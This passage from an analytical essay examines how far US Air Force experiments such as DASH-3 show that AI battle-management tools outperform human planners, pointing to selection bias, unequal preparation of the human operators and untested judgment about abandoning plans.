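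Both statements could be true if people's plans were flawed about as often, but the general did not say how often they were. The Department of War mentioned one case in which 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and wrote that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. It gave no comparable percentage for people. It also described the final demonstrations as comparing people working alone with people working with machines, so it is unclear whether "on par" refers to the software's raw output or to plans that an operator had already checked.

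The counts of plans are also inconsistent. The machine produced about three times as many plans as the people according to the general's figures, but 30 times as many according to the official account, in which two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The figures presumably cover different tools or reflect different ways of counting. A commander can't read 300 solutions to one problem, so the share that would work matters more than the total.

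DASH-3 has the most striking result. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that people took around 19 minutes and that only 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Seven teams took part, and the account gives no scores for the other six. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 85 percent of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the best score to about 93 percent on average. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but an army that bought an average tool might get far less than 97 percent.

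The people in DASH-3 also faced difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the program, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators were used to classified networks but had to work with unclassified imitations. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon statistics, and the people often forgot or misremembered the contents. The company with the winning tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written parts beforehand so that its software could process them.

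Although the facts were the same, the preparation differed, and a fairer contest would have given the operators a staff officer to turn the 20 pages into a usable summary. The 48 percent measures how whoever is available handles an unfamiliar problem under pressure. That is a realistic standard for a war that starts suddenly, but it is much weaker evidence of how a competent crew would do the work it trained for.

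The Air Force's account also leaves out who judged the plans and whether they knew which ones came from software. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused problems for the tools in DASH-2, and human operators added its effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

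For mission command, the larger gap is that these contests tested how well people and machines make plans. In each case somebody had already identified the problem and asked for a solution. Nobody has published figures from them on whether an operator or a tool noticed partway through that a plan had stopped serving its purpose, or on how often either would have dropped a plan that was still sound. A tool's 97 percent rate of writing valid plans doesn't show how well it would judge when to drop one.

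Later experiments have moved a little closer to a fair comparison. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes one from May 2026 in which the Air Force linked several tools together. A captain said that his team could finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way, and reported only gains in speed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes an officer as saying that the scenarios for the latest sprint included "real-time changes in the rules of engagement". A change like that can create a real misfit, because it can make a good plan forbidden while aircraft are already on their way. The published account does not give the number of crews or tools that caught it. The Air Force could find out with fairly little effort in its next sprint by making such a change in one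 run out of four, leaving the others alone, and recording who noticed and who raised false alarms.
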